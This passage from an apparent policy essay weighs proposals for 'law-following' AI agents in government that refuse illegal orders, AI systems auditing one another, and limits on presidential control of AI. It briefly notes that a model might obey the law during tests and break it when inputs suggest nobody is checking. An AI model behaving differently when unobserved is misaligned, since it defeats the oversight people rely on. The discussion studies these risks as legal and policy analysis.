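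A pause by emergency order could create the very lead that makes domestic limits hard to enforce, a danger that neither side of this exchange discusses. A president who halted private development would probably exempt the military and the intelligence agencies, which would keep working while everyone else stopped. A statute could instead cover the government's own projects and let courts enforce the rule, and its drafters should make sure that it does.

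### Building the limits into the systems

In a 2026 research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI could also strengthen the other branches. Government AI systems might automatically report certain abuses to Congress, or comply with subpoenas and court orders without waiting for an official to agree. Other AI systems could audit them and reveal only whether they had broken a rule, to protect secrets. If AI gave courts expertise comparable to the executive's, they would have less reason to defer to it.

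These are good ideas, but presidents would resist most of them, and the executive buys and configures its own systems. Congress is also slow to adopt anything as a body because its members want different things. Rozenshtein would restore the Office of Technology Assessment, which once gave Congress its own technical advice. That would be an inexpensive first step, though he admits that members who understand AI may still defer to the president.

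O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose a more direct limit, a law that would require AI agents in high-stakes government work to refuse illegal orders and would bar from that work any agent that could not be shown to do so. Current models can read statutes and court rulings directly, so programmers would not have to translate each law into code, which earlier writers assumed would be necessary. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore think an agent could follow core parts of constitutional and criminal law much as a conscientious official does, and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

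Such a system would have helped in some past disputes. For example, an agent that obeyed court orders might have turned the deportation planes around. The system would not have helped Fred Korematsu, because Congress and the Supreme Court had both approved what the army was doing. It would also not prevent the surveillance that Amodei feared, which existing law may permit.

Someone also has to decide which orders are illegal. If the agent followed the president's legal view, it would have kept bombing Libya after the 60-day limit. If it followed its own reading of the law, it might refuse an order in combat that a court would later uphold. Most of these conflicts could be avoided if the agent refused only orders that violated a court order or were clearly criminal, but it would then obey any other order that the president's lawyers could plausibly defend.

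The technical problems are just as serious. Rozenshtein says that nobody has worked out how to teach a model what following the law means, and *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado 2025) treats technical feasibility as a constraint separate from the legal ones. A model might obey the law during tests and break it when its inputs suggested that nobody was checking. A government that held the weights could also retrain the model to stop refusing. Outside inspectors would need the executive to keep giving them access to the versions actually in use.

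Current law may discourage companies from building such systems. A model that refuses only illegal orders should be compatible with the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use". But the D.C. Circuit held that training restrictions into a model can make its supplier a security risk whatever the supplier's motive, and it did not exempt restrictions against lawbreaking. Congress could fix this by amending section 4713 to protect suppliers whose models refuse unlawful orders.

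The alternative is to keep AI agents out of the most dangerous government jobs. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on when that would be right, but they doubt that a broad ban would be wise. A ban would deny citizens better services, and officials may need trusted AI to supervise other AI. They also expect foreign governments to adopt AI agents, which would put pressure on the United States to do the same. That pressure would be much weaker for a government with a decisive lead, which could leave policing and prisons to people for longer.
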